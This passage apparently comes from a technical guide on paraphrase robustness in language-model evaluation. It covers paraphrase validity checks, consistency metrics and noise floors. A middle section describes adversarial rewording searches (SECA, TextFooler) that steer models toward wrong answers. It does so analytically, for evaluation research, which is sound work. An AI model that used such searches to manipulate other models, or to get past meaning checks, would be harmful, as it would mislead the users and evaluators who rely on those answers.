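Added text needs similar care. Suppose a problem says that a farmer has 12 sheep and sells 5, and asks how many are left. Adding "The farmer's barn is red" doesn't change the answer. Adding "The farmer bought three sheep last week" isn't meant to change it either, but a reader may reasonably wonder whether the 12 includes those three.

### Paraphrases that change the question

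A full paraphrase can alter every part of a sentence and still be valid. *Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025) rewords "Who was the British Prime Minister after Arthur Balfour?" as "Who succeeded Arthur Balfour as Prime Minister of Britain?", which has the same answer. The paraphrases in the next table stay closer to the original wording but change the meaning.

| Original | Paraphrase | Right answers |
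|---|---|---|
| What is the chance of rolling at least two sixes with three dice? | What is the chance of rolling two sixes with three dice? | 16/216 and 15/216 |
| How many countries have been members of the European Union? | How many countries are members of the European Union? | 28 and 27 |
| Which country won the most medals at the 2008 Summer Olympics? | Which country won the most golds at the 2008 Summer Olympics? | United States and China |

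The first paraphrase drops "at least", the second changes the tense, and the third uses a narrower noun. All three are fluent, so they would pass a check for natural English.

Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, told human checkers to reject paraphrases that flipped a negation, reversed a comparison, swapped a subject and object, or changed a tense, number, name or modality (from "may" to "will", for example). Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the paraphrases under instructions that also forbade shifts in scope, such as "some" to "most". The checkers corrected 12 of 300 English paraphrases, 11 of them for errors of meaning. The median correction changed one word. When the same model translated the paraphrases into Serbian, the checkers corrected 29.3% of the translations, so a low error rate in English is weak evidence about other languages.

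Fault rates also depend on the model that writes the paraphrases. *InfiniteScienceGym* (2026) reports a manual check of 50 paraphrases from each of three models. GPT-OSS 20B preserved the meaning in 96% of cases, Qwen3 4B in 78% and Gemma 3 27B in 62%. Gemma's paraphrases were fluent in 96% of cases, so many read well but changed the meaning. With only 50 paraphrases per model, these figures are uncertain by at least several percentage points, but the gap between the best and worst is too large to be due to chance.

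Simple rules catch some errors. For mathematics problems, *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) describes a program that compares the numbers in each paraphrase with those in the original and requests a new paraphrase if they differ. This check would catch 24 = 3p but not the missing "at least", because the numbers in the dice question stay the same.

### The procedure of Faghih and colleagues

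Faghih and colleagues used several checks to build sets of paraphrases from four benchmarks: SimpleQA and TruthfulQA for facts, and GSM8K and MATH-500 for mathematics. Each paraphrase went through four steps.

1. **Generation.** GPT-4.1-mini rewrote the question, following a hint. Some hints concerned structure, such as reordering the clauses, and others asked for a tone, such as formal or casual. The prompt forbade any change of meaning.
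2. **Word overlap.** A program counted the words shared with the original and divided by the length of the shorter text. It rejected paraphrases that scored 0.8 or more.
3. **Model judge.** GPT-4.1-mini answered yes or no to whether the two questions had the same intent and meaning, with no constraint added or removed.
4. **Two-way entailment.** One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. A separate model, trained to recognise entailment, had to find that the original entailed the paraphrase and that the paraphrase entailed the original, with a score of at least 0.75 each way.

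The overlap filter would reject the pair of *Seinfeld* questions used earlier. "On which network did *Seinfeld* premiere?" has six words and shares five of them with "On which network did *Seinfeld* originally air?", for an overlap of 0.83. "Which network first broadcast *Seinfeld*?" shares three of its five words, so it passes with an overlap of 0.6. The filter is meant to remove near-copies, but it also happens to reject all three faulty paraphrases in the table above. It would not catch the same mistake in a looser rewording, such as "How likely are you to roll two sixes with three dice?", which has an overlap of 0.45.

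Entailment has to be checked in both directions because the original may still entail a rewording that drops a condition. "She rolled exactly two sixes" entails "She rolled at least two sixes", but the second sentence doesn't entail the first. The model judge, GPT-4.1-mini, also wrote the paraphrases, so if it misses a distinction when writing, it may miss it again when judging.

Five people then judged whether the two questions in each of about 1,250 pairs "ask the exact same thing". They agreed with the automatic procedure on 98.0% of pairs from TruthfulQA, 96.9% from SimpleQA, 94.6% from MATH-500 and 92.4% from GSM8K. The lower figures for mathematics are plausible, since rewording can drop more conditions from a word problem than from a short factual question.

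Many studies do less checking, partly because of scale. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) requested five paraphrases for each of 53,966 benchmark questions, with an instruction to avoid negations. That makes almost 270,000 paraphrases, too many for people to read.

### What a few faulty paraphrases can do

If the pairs that people checked are typical of those that passed, between 2% and 8% of the accepted paraphrases are faulty. Let $f$ be the share of faulty pairs, $r$ the rate at which answers change on valid pairs, and $s$ the rate at which they change on faulty pairs. The measured rate of changed answers is

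$$m = (1-f)\,r + f\,s$$

Since $s$ can't exceed 1, the rate on valid pairs is at least

$$r \ge \frac{m-f}{1-f}$$

If answers change on 20% of all pairs, the rate on valid pairs is at least 18.4% when 2% of pairs are faulty and at least 13.0% when 8% are. If answers change on 5% of all pairs, the minimum is 3.1% when 2% of pairs are faulty. When 8% are faulty, the minimum is zero, because the faulty pairs alone could account for every changed answer. These minimums assume that the model changes its answer on every faulty pair. In practice, a model often gives the same answer to a faulty paraphrase, either because it misses the shift in meaning or because the shift doesn't change the right answer.

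Faulty paraphrases are a greater risk for measures that use all of a question's wordings. If each paraphrase independently has probability $f$ of being faulty, the chance that a set of eight contains at least one faulty paraphrase is $1-(1-f)^8$, which is 15% when $f$ is 2% and 49% when $f$ is 8%. Any measure that one faulty paraphrase can spoil, such as the share of questions a model answers correctly in every wording, could therefore make a consistent model look unreliable.

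A majority vote is much less sensitive to faulty paraphrases. It is used to calculate the mismatch rate, which is the share of questions whose original answer differs from the most common answer across the wording set. With $f$ at 8%, the chance that five or more of eight paraphrases are faulty is below 2 in 10,000, again assuming that faults occur at random. But faults may cluster, because a question that is easy to misread may be misread in every paraphrase. If every paraphrase of 8% of the questions were faulty, the mismatch rate could reach 8% even for a model that responds perfectly to meaning.

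Faghih and colleagues added GPT-5 as a second judge of the GSM8K paraphrases, which raised agreement with people to about 97.7%. With both judges required to approve each paraphrase, GPT-4.1's mismatch rate fell from 3.09% to 1.98%. The rate for Llama-3 8B, a weaker model, fell only from 13.68% to 13.10%. Faulty paraphrases may therefore explain a good part of the small mismatch rates of strong models, but very little of the large rates of weak ones. The comparison isn't exact, because the stricter check also reduced the average number of paraphrases per question from 8.44 to 7.30, which can change the majority answer by itself.

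A stricter judge also rejects good paraphrases. With GPT-5.4-mini as the second judge, the average number of paraphrases per question fell 48%, to 4.37. People had disagreed with only 7.6% of the pairs they checked on GSM8K, so by their standard most of the rejected paraphrases were valid. If the rejected paraphrases have more unusual wording, the remaining set is easier than ordinary speech. Faghih and colleagues call their results conservative lower bounds for a similar reason. However, the remaining faults raise the measured rates, so the results may not be lower bounds for the strongest models.

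### Searching for the worst rewording

An adversarial search over text needs an objective that measures damage, a constraint that excludes changes of meaning, and a limit on how many times it may query the model. Liang and colleagues' method, SECA, attacks multiple-choice questions. Given the original question $x_0$ and a chosen wrong option $y^*$, it looks for the rewording $x$ that solves

$$\max_x\ \log P(y^* \mid x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{SE}(x, x_0) = 1$$

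Here $P(y^* \mid x)$ is the probability that the model chooses the wrong option, and SE is 1 if a checking model accepts the two questions as equivalent. In each round, GPT-4.1-nano writes several rewordings of the current candidates. The program keeps those that make the wrong option more likely than the best rewording so far does, and GPT-4.1-mini checks them for equivalence. Of the rewordings that pass, those that make the wrong option most likely become the candidates for the next round. The search ends when the wrong option is likely enough or the search reaches its limit on rounds.

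Checking meaning only after measuring damage saves calls to the more expensive model. It also means that faulty rewordings are over-represented among those checked, because changing the question often changes the answer.

For example, suppose that 4% of the rewordings a model writes are faulty. Valid rewordings produce a wrong answer 2% of the time and faulty ones produce an apparently wrong answer 60% of the time. Of all the rewordings that seem to work, the share that are faulty is

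$$\frac{0.04 \times 0.6}{0.04 \times 0.6 + 0.96 \times 0.02} \approx 0.56$$

Although only 1 rewording in 25 is faulty, faulty rewordings account for more than half of the apparent successes. If a better model fails on just 0.5% of valid rewordings, that share rises to 83%. A larger query budget increases the problem, since 100 independent rewordings have a 98% chance of including at least one faulty one.

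Liang and colleagues compared their checker with two human annotators. It accepted every pair that either annotator considered equivalent, but one annotator judged only 77.4% of the accepted pairs equivalent, and the other only 67.7%. These figures are rough, since the published ratios would fit a sample of only 52 pairs. They still undercut the paper's claim of almost no equivalence errors, because the researchers counted those errors with the same checker that had approved the rewordings.

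*Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) proposes a "real" attack success rate, which counts only the examples that people judge to have kept their meaning. Multiplying SECA's success rates by the checker's two precision figures gives a rough version of this measure. For Llama-3-3B, the rate would fall from 80% of questions to between 54% and 62%, compared with 48% for the original wording. For Qwen-2.5-7B, it would fall from 37% to between 25% and 29%, compared with 10% for the original wording. The original wording has a success rate because Liang and colleagues counted a question as a success if any of 30 attempts produced a wrong answer with a false or unfaithful explanation. After the correction, the attack probably still has an effect on Qwen, but its effect on Llama could be quite small.

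Constraints can affect an attack's success rate far more than the search method does. Morris and colleagues compared two synonym-swapping attacks on a classifier of film reviews under the same strict constraints. A simple search succeeded on 10.6% of reviews with an average of 27 queries, and a more thorough one on 12.0% with 4,432. Under the loose constraints of an earlier attack, the simple search succeeded on 91.1%. Success rates from two papers are therefore comparable only if their constraints match.

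*Hallucination-R1* (2026) argues that most paraphrase tests aim to preserve meaning and vary the language, but don't look for the patterns that expose factual errors. A generator trained to find such patterns would be useful, but its output would need closer checking than ordinary paraphrases, for the same reason that search results do.

### Embeddings, entailment models and human judges

Many attacks use embedding similarity as their constraint. An embedding model converts a text into a list of numbers, and texts about similar things get similar lists. Cosine similarity compares two lists and is 1 when they point in the same direction. It is fast enough to run at every step of a search, but it measures whether texts are related more than whether they mean the same thing. Chiang and Lee replaced words in news stories with their opposites and found that sentence similarity fell no faster than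 it did with synonyms. When they used random common words instead, similarity stayed above roughly 0.80. The minimum similarity that attacks require is often about 0.85 or lower.

Raising the similarity threshold helps rewordings keep their meaning. Morris and colleagues used human ratings to choose minimum similarity scores of 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences. People rated the resulting examples between 3.94 and 4.18 out of 5 for preserved meaning, compared with 3.05 to 3.41 before. But Chiang and Lee found that words score as more similar to their other grammatical forms, such as "recommend" and "recommends", than to true synonyms, so a strict threshold leaves mainly ungrammatical swaps. Morris and colleagues had added a grammar checker to remove these. However, a search can exploit weaknesses in the checker as easily as weaknesses in the model under test. When Chiang and Lee deliberately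 put an average of 4.37 verbs per text into the wrong form, the checker found an average of 0.97 errors.

Entailment models are a better match for the task because they test whether one text follows from another, so they can in principle separate "at least two" from "exactly two". They still make classification errors, and someone has to choose a threshold. They are also awkward to use on questions, because a question is neither true nor false and most of their training examples are statements. A language model used as a judge can compare questions directly and follow detailed instructions, but the SECA results show that it can be too lenient.

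Human judgement is the standard for all these checks, but it depends on what people are asked. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), which introduced the TextFooler attack, had judges rate two texts as similar, ambiguous or dissimilar. Morris and colleagues argue that people may call two sentences similar when only a few words differ, even if the meaning has changed. They instead asked whether the changes preserved the meaning, and TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28 out of 5, below the 4 that means "agree". In one example, a "riveting" film became a "baffling" one.

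Human checkers also disagree with each other. Karne's two English checkers made the same decision on all 100 sentences they both saw, but the two Serbian checkers agreed on only 77. Karne paid each checker $125 to $200 per 200 pairs, or roughly $0.60 to $1 per pair. At that price, checking eight paraphrases of each of 1,000 questions once would cost $5,000 to $8,000. That is affordable for a published benchmark but impractical inside a search that makes thousands of queries.

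Evaluators can reduce the human work by using automatic checks during generation or search, then having people read every pair whose answer changed, because faulty paraphrases concentrate there. The reviewers should also read a random sample of the unchanged pairs, without knowing which group a pair came from. Otherwise, faults would be removed only where they count against the model, and the corrected rate of answer changes would be slightly too low.

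## Scoring how consistent the answers are

After a model answers every wording of a question, an evaluator labels each answer, for example as right or wrong, and combines the labels into a score. Faghih and colleagues report a dozen such scores. Some measure how often the answers change, and others measure how often they are right.

### Four questions in five wordings

Suppose a model answers four questions in five wordings each, one of which is the benchmark's original wording.

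| Question | Original wording | Four paraphrases | Wordings right | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | All right | 5 of 5 | Right |
| 2 | Right | All wrong | 1 of 5 | Wrong |
| 3 | Wrong | All right | 4 of 5 | Right |
| 4 | Wrong | All wrong | 0 of 5 | Wrong |

There are three ways to calculate the model's accuracy. Original accuracy is the share of questions it gets right in the original wording, which is what a benchmark normally reports. Average accuracy is the share of wordings it gets right on each question, averaged over the questions. Majority-vote accuracy is the share of questions whose most common answer across the wording set is right. All three are 50% here, although the results on questions 2 and 3 depend entirely on the wording.

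The other scores for the same answers are less uniform.

| Score | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatch rate | Share of questions whose original answer differs from the most common one | 50% |
| Right-to-wrong flip rate | Of the questions right in the original wording, the share whose most common answer is wrong | 50% |
| Wrong-to-right flip rate | Of the questions wrong in the original wording, the share whose most common answer is right | 50% |
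| Mixed sets | Share of wording sets with more than one label | 50% |
| Strict accuracy | Share of questions right in every wording | 25% |
| Any-wording accuracy | Share of questions right in at least one wording | 75% |
| Pairwise agreement | Chance that two different wordings of a question get the same label | 80% |
| Entropy | Spread of the labels within a set, in bits, averaged over the sets | 0.36 |

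When answers are labeled right or wrong, a mixed set has at least one of each, so the share of mixed sets always equals any-wording accuracy minus strict accuracy.

The two flip rates are easy to misread because they have different denominators. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4.1 got 912 questions right and 58 wrong in the original wording. After rewording, 17 of the right answers became wrong, a right-to-wrong flip rate of 1.9%, and 13 of the wrong answers became right, a wrong-to-right rate of 22.4%. The second rate is much higher, although the model lost more right answers than it gained. Its accuracy fell by four questions in 970, or 0.4 percentage points, while its mismatch rate was 30 in 970, or 3.1%. Qwen3 4B in its reasoning mode had a wrong-to-right flip rate of 100% on MATH-500, a harder set of mathematics problems, because it had missed only one question in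 the original wording.

### Agreement within a wording set

The share of mixed sets counts a set with one stray answer the same as an evenly split set. Pairwise agreement, the fraction of pairs whose grades match, distinguishes the two. The five wordings of question 2 make ten pairs. The six pairs among the four wrong answers agree, and the four pairs that include the right answer disagree, so agreement is 0.6. Question 3 also scores 0.6, and questions 1 and 4 score 1, so the average is 0.8. Elazar and colleagues also measured pairwise agreement, but compared the answers themselves instead of their grades.

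Faghih and colleagues use a close relative of this score. If $p_l$ is the share of a set's wordings with label $l$, they calculate

$$1-\sum_l p_l^2$$

and describe it as the chance that two randomly drawn paraphrases get different labels. The formula allows the same wording to come up twice, and a wording always agrees with itself. It gives 0.32 for question 2, whereas two different wordings disagree 40% of the time. With $m$ wordings, the result is $(m-1)/m$ times the disagreement between different wordings, so a small set looks more consistent than a large one.

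Entropy is $-\sum_l p_l\log_2 p_l$. It is 0 when every label is the same and 0.72 bits for a set split four to one. To put it on a scale from 0 to 1, Faghih and colleagues divide it by the logarithm of the number of paraphrases, so a set reaches 1 only if every paraphrase has a different label. An even split between right and wrong therefore scores 0.50 with four paraphrases and 0.33 with eight, although the model is equally unstable in both cases. Pairwise agreement between different wordings is easier to interpret, and its expected value doesn't depend on the size of the set.

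A model can be consistently wrong, so *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a medical reasoning benchmark that runs each case several times, splits the cases with full agreement into those the model gets right every time and those where it gives the same wrong verdict every time. In the four-question example, each group makes up 25% of the questions.

### What counts as the same answer

Suppose a model answers five wordings of the *Seinfeld* question with ABC, CBS, Fox, HBO and PBS. All five answers are wrong, so under right/wrong labels the model is perfectly consistent. If the evaluator compares the networks, no two answers agree.

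This affects weak models most, because they give more wrong answers, which can differ from one another. Faghih and colleagues calculated disagreement on the mathematics problems twice, once with right/wrong labels and once with each numerical answer as its own label. The table gives their results on MATH-500.

| Model | Average accuracy | Disagreement, right/wrong | Disagreement, numerical answer |
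|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.5% | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 55.4% | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| GPT-3.5 | 43.3% | 0.13 | 0.35 |
| Llama-3 8B | 26.6% | 0.11 | 0.45 |

By right/wrong labels, Llama-3 8B is slightly more consistent than GPT-3.5. By its actual answers, it is the least consistent of the four.

Faghih and colleagues labeled answers to factual questions as correct, incorrect or not attempted, so a switch from a wrong answer to "I don't know" counts as a mismatch. The model mentioned earlier with a 23% mismatch rate and no net change in accuracy was Qwen3 1.7B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Of the 385 questions, 22 went from correct to incorrect or not attempted, and 22 went the other way. The other 45 mismatches were switches between incorrect and not attempted. Those switches matter to users, who would rather get no answer than a false one, but only about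 11% of the questions changed in whether the answer was correct.

Scoring with three labels still misses changes from one wrong answer to another. GPT-4.1-mini answered 80% of SimpleQA questions wrong in their original wording, and its mismatch rate was only 6.9%. That rate would be the same whether the model repeated one wrong answer in every wording or gave a new one each time.

In multiple-choice tests, an evaluator can compare the chosen options. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* did this for 34 models, using each original question and five paraphrases of it. On average, the models chose the same option every time for about 70% to 85% of questions, depending on the benchmark. They chose three different options for between 1.6% and 4.8% of questions, and all four options for less than 1%.

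That study also found that accuracy and consistency rose together among models with more than 15 billion parameters (a correlation of 0.79), but that among smaller models the more consistent ones tended to be less accurate (−0.51). The weakest models probably explain much of the negative correlation. Four of them have the same accuracy as one another, to two decimal places, on each of the six benchmarks, always between 22% and 27%. This would happen if all four always chose the same option number. The researchers kept the options in their original order, so such a model would be perfectly consistent whatever the question said.

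### How the number of wordings changes the score

Strict accuracy falls as the evaluator adds wordings. If a model has a 0.9 chance of getting each wording right, independently of the others, its chance of getting all $m$ right is $0.9^m$, which is 59% with five wordings and 35% with ten. Any-wording accuracy rises. Under the same independence assumption, a model with a 0.1 chance on each wording gets at least one right 41% of the time with five wordings and 65% with ten. Scores based on different numbers of wordings are therefore not comparable.

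The mismatch rate is affected too, because the original answer counts toward the majority. In a set of three, the original differs from the majority only if both paraphrases get the opposite grade. If every grade were a coin toss, the mismatch rate would be 25% with three wordings and 31% with five, and it would approach 50% in very large sets. Sets with an even number of wordings can tie, so the evaluator has to choose a rule for ties before looking at the results.

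The share of questions with a single answer can only fall or stay the same as paraphrases are added, because another wording can't reduce the number of different answers already given. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* reports that this share fell with every added paraphrase, and takes this as a sign that paraphrasing increasingly confuses the models, but only the size of the fall is informative.

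Real answers are not independent, because some questions are easy however the evaluator words them. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) gives the relevant inequality: if the chance of success $p$ varies from case to case,

$$\mathbb{E}[p^m] \ge (\mathbb{E}[p])^m$$

so strict accuracy is at least as high as the independent calculation suggests. In the extreme case, a model that is always right on 90% of questions and always wrong on the rest has a strict accuracy of 90% with any number of wordings.

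Results on current models show how large the difference can be, although they come from repeating the same task instead of rewording it. On *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 69% of single runs and passed all eight runs on 44% of tasks. If every run had an independent 69% chance of success, it would have passed all eight on 5% of tasks. Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had similar single-run success rates (29% and 28%), but Kimi K3 passed all eight runs on 0% of tasks and Gemini 3.8 Flash on 18%. Gemini's successes came mostly from the same tasks each time, while Kimi's were scattered across different tasks.

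Failures across paraphrases also tend to cluster on the same questions. *Hallucination-R1* took questions that GPT-5 had answered correctly and reworded them with a generator trained to cause errors. On one dataset, a single paraphrase caused an error on 9.8% of the questions, and at least one of five paraphrases did so on 25.3%. If the failures were independent, the second figure would be about 40%. Both error rates are probably higher than ordinary rewording would produce, given the generator's training.

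An evaluator can compare sets of different sizes by imagining a fixed number of wordings, $k$, drawn at random from each one. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, a follow-up to their first study, give the formulas. If $c$ of a question's $m$ wordings are right, the estimated chances that all $k$ are right and that at least one is right are

$$\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1-\frac{\binom{m-c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}$$

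The researchers call the averages of these values over all questions Reliable@k and Access@k. A question with eight right answers out of ten adds nothing to strict accuracy. With $k = 5$, it contributes $56/252$, or 22%, to Reliable@k, which can be fairly compared with results from sets of five wordings. The shortcut $0.8^5$ would give 33%, and it overestimates on average. Each set needs at least $k$ wordings, so the researchers dropped questions with fewer than five.

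In the four-question example, Reliable@2, which requires both of two answers to be right, is 40%, and Access@2, which requires at least one to be right, is 60%. The two always add up to twice the average accuracy, so if two models have the same average accuracy, the one with the higher Reliable@2 has the lower Access@2. The same trade-off often holds for larger $k$. In 53% of 118 pairs of models whose average accuracy differed by at most two points, the model with the higher Reliable@5 had the lower Access@5. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark, Llama-3 8B and Llama-3.1 8B were within 0.1 points of each other on average accuracy, but Llama-3 8B was 10.0 points higher on Reliable@5 and 9.3 points lower on Access@5.

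Which model is better depends on what happens to a wrong answer. If software tests catch every error and the user can ask again, a model that answers many questions correctly in only some wordings is more useful. If nobody checks the answers, the user needs a model that is correct in every wording, even if it covers fewer questions. The choice of score also affects the rankings of newer models. On the business tasks in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on average success over 20 runs, but second on its estimated chance of succeeding 20 times in a row.

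Other useful scores fall between "at least one" and "all". *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) counts the share of problems on which a model's success rate is at least some threshold. With a threshold of 80%, the model in the four-question example would score 50%, because question 3 now qualifies. This score tolerates one faulty paraphrase in a set of five, whereas strict accuracy doesn't. *RoParQ* (2025) summarises consistency as XParaCon, a logarithmic score based on how much accuracy varies between paraphrases.

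### The results of Faghih and colleagues

In their first study, published in July 2026, Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models on the checked paraphrases from all four benchmarks. Each model always gave its most probable answer, to limit random variation. Average and majority-vote accuracy mostly stayed within five points of original accuracy, and the largest change was 7.3 points. Mismatch rates reached 23.3%, and up to 47.6% of a model's wording sets were mixed. The table gives results, in percent, for some of the models on TruthfulQA.

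| Model | Original | Average | Majority vote | Mismatch rate | Strict | Any wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 76.3 | 73.7 | 75.1 | 9.1 | 58.5 | 85.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 65.2 | 61.3 | 62.4 | 13.7 | 44.1 | 75.5 |
| GPT-4o | 56.6 | 55.8 | 56.3 | 16.4 | 40.2 | 72.2 |
| Llama-3 8B | 28.8 | 29.6 | 28.8 | 17.2 | 13.1 | 51.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 16.9 | 18.3 | 16.9 | 23.1 | 7.0 | 37.4 |

Wording affects whether a model answers a question correctly, although the three accuracy columns barely show this. GPT-4.1, the strongest model in the table, answered 76% of questions correctly in the original wording but only 59% correctly in every wording. GPT-4o answered 32% of questions correctly in some wordings but not in others.

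*What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) found the same pattern in four systems that answer questions about pathology slides. Paraphrasing the questions had no detectable effect on any system's accuracy, but it changed between 8% and 23% of the answers.

The figures for mixed sets and strict accuracy on GSM8K need caution because Faghih and colleagues' tables are inconsistent. One table gives GPT-4.1 a strict accuracy of 70.0%, and another gives 87.2%. Only the lower figure fits the model's other scores. Its any-wording accuracy was 96.5%, so a strict accuracy of 87.2% would leave 9.3% of sets mixed. But its average disagreement was 0.08, and a set can't score above 0.5 with right/wrong labels, so at least about 15% of sets must have been mixed. The same comparison suggests that the maximum for mixed sets, 47.6% for Qwen3 0.6B on GSM8K, is too low. That model had an any-wording accuracy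 of 87.1%, and the lower of its two strict accuracies was 22.2%, which implies that about 65% of its sets were mixed.

Larger models were generally more consistent. In the Qwen3 family, the mismatch rate fell from 17.7% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model to 4.1% for the 32-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, and from 23.3% to 6.2% on MATH-500. SimpleQA was an exception. The smallest model had the lowest mismatch rate in the family, at 9.1%, mainly because it consistently declined to answer. It declined 90% of the questions in their original wording and got none right.

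Reasoning in writing before answering also helped on most of the benchmarks. It raised Qwen3 32B's strict accuracy on TruthfulQA from 44.1% to 69.8%, and lowered Qwen3 8B's mismatch rate from 15.7% to 8.0%. But on SimpleQA, reasoning increased the mismatch rate at four of the six model sizes. Qwen3 32B's rate rose from 15.0% to 20.5%, and the share of questions it declined rose from 28% to 46%, which left more room for switches between answering and declining. These comparisons are approximate because the runs with reasoning covered fewer questions (840 instead of 1,024 for Qwen3 32B on SimpleQA).

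The follow-up study found clearer harm from reasoning on MMLU. Averaged over the six Qwen3 sizes, it lowered original accuracy by 3.0 points and strict accuracy by 10.9. Qwen3 8B gained 6.2 points of original accuracy but lost 4.4 points of strict accuracy, so a developer who looked only at the benchmark score would have seen an improvement. Faghih and colleagues do not establish why reasoning helped consistency in mathematics but hurt it on MMLU.

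All 13 models in the first study date from 2025 or earlier, and the newest in the follow-up is GPT-5.4-Mini. Neither study includes a late-2026 frontier model such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. The trend with model size suggests that these newer models would have lower mismatch rates, at least on GSM8K, where GPT-4.1's rate was already 3.1%. Answers to harder questions can be less stable, and the *FinancialAuditBench* results show that frontier models still succeed only intermittently on difficult tasks.

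### Whether one right answer shows knowledge

Faghih and colleagues interpret any-wording accuracy as an approximate upper limit on a model's "latent knowledge", meaning facts it has learned but doesn't always retrieve. They argue that a right answer is very unlikely to be a lucky guess because the models write free-form answers. For example, picking a city at random would rarely give the capital of France, because there are thousands of cities.

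The argument rules out a uniform guess over all cities, but a model can guess from a much shorter list. Suppose it has narrowed a question to five plausible answers, including the right one, and each change in wording effectively picks one of them at random. The model then gives the right answer at least once 67% of the time with five wordings and 89% with ten. Having the right answer on the shortlist reflects some knowledge, but not enough to identify which of the five is right, and a user who saw all the model's answers couldn't tell either. In a four-option test such as MMLU, a model that guessed at random would have an any-wording accuracy of 76% with five wordings.

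Dragoi and colleagues document the problem using a test set of probability questions with only 30 different answers. After 8,192 attempts, a model without special training in reasoning had solved every question at least once. When they required even a modest success rate on each question, the share it solved dropped quickly.

The results of Faghih and colleagues allow a partial test of how much of the any-wording gain comes from isolated successes. Of the SimpleQA questions that GPT-4.1 did not get right in the original wording, it got 20.4% right in at least one wording, but right was the most common grade on only 7.2%. On TruthfulQA, the figures were 44.8% and 13.5%. Roughly a third of the apparent latent knowledge is therefore well supported, because the model usually gave the right answer across wordings. Some of the rest may be real knowledge that is hard to retrieve, but lucky picks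 from a shortlist of answers would look the same.

For a stronger test, the evaluator could choose a plausible wrong answer (a decoy) to each question in advance and count how often the model gives it in response to at least one wording. If decoys turn up almost as often as right answers among the questions the model originally missed, the any-wording score mostly measures guessing. Finding far more right answers than equally plausible decoys would be much better evidence of latent knowledge. Faghih and colleagues did not run this comparison, but they did have models paraphrase questions before answering, which raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on part of SimpleQA by only 2.4 points.

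Any-wording accuracy can also miss facts that a model knows, so it is not a true upper limit on the model's knowledge. It counts only the answers the model writes, and *Inside-Out* (2025) found cases in which a model could rank the right answer above every wrong candidate but did not produce it once in 1,000 attempts.

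## Separating the effect of wording from random variation and grading errors

A model may answer NBC to one wording of the *Seinfeld* question and ABC to another even if the change of wording had no effect. Language models usually pick each token partly at random, so the first wording might have produced ABC on a second try. Grading problems can also look like changed answers. The grader, which may be a program, a person or another language model, can misread a correct reply or find no answer in a reply with the wrong format.

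| Explanation | Example | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | One wording gives NBC in one run and ABC in the next | Run the same wording several times and measure how often the answer changes anyway |
| Misread reply | The answer key has "50 years", and a program marks "fifty years" wrong | Grade the same replies by a second method and have people check a sample |
| Format failure | The reply names the right category but leaves out a bracket, so a program can't extract it | Count unreadable replies separately and look for the answer with a more lenient method |

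These controls assume that the paraphrases have already passed checks on their meaning.

### Comparing rewordings with repeats

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 90% of the time in one wording and 60% of the time in another. If an evaluator runs each wording once, one result will be right and the other wrong 42% of the time. But two runs of the first wording would differ in correctness 18% of the time and two runs of the second 48% of the time, for an average of 33%. Rewording therefore accounts for only 9 of the 42 percentage points.

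In general, let $p_k$ and $q_k$ be the chances of answer $k$ in the two wordings. The agreement between wordings minus the average agreement between repeats is

$$\sum_k p_kq_k-\frac12\Bigl(\sum_k p_k^2+\sum_k q_k^2\Bigr)=-\frac12\sum_k(p_k-q_k)^2$$

This difference is zero if the wordings give the same distribution of answers and negative otherwise. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) used it in *JudgeSense* to test language models that grade other models' output, running each of two instructions twice on every item.

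Randomness can hide an effect of wording, so a small difference in agreement does not always mean that a model is stable. If a model always gives one answer to the first wording and another to the second, rewording lowers agreement by 100 points. If randomness weakens those preferences to 60–40 and 40–60, rewording lowers agreement by only 4 points. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore do not interpret results where repeats agree less than 90% of the time.

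When Claude Haiku 4.5 rated summaries one at a time, its ratings agreed 99.8% of the time when the same prompt was repeated and 79.2% of the time when the prompt was reworded, a drop of 20.6 points. When it rated the same summaries in batches of fifty through an agent harness (software that runs a model on multi-step tasks), the figures were 68.4% and 56.0%, a drop of 12.4 points. Both kinds of agreement were lower in batches, so the smaller drop is not evidence of greater stability.

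### Measuring a noise floor

A noise floor is the instability that a metric would show from random sampling alone. *The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026) estimated it in an experiment that placed meaningless strings of three to eight letters before benchmark questions.

They made ten such texts, each 10,000 tokens long, and tested eight models on up to 500 questions from each of four benchmarks. Each model answered each question 20 times without added text and twice with each of the ten texts, so each question had 20 trials in both conditions. The models used no written reasoning, or as little as their settings allowed.

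Let $s_{i0}$ be the chance of a right answer to question $i$ without added text, and $s_{ij}$ the chance with text $j$. With $M$ texts, the change on question $i$ is

$$\Delta_i=\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}s_{ij}-s_{i0}$$

Averaging $\Delta_i$ over the questions gives the change in accuracy, in which gains and losses cancel. The average absolute change, which Zhang and colleagues call instability, counts both:

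$$\mathcal I=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}|\Delta_i|$$

Worst-tail degradation is the average drop on the most harmed questions. If $\Delta_{(1)}$ is the most negative change, $\Delta_{(2)}$ the next, and $m$ is 10% of the number of questions, rounded up, it is

$$\mathcal W=-\frac1m\sum_{\ell=1}^{m}\Delta_{(\ell)}$$

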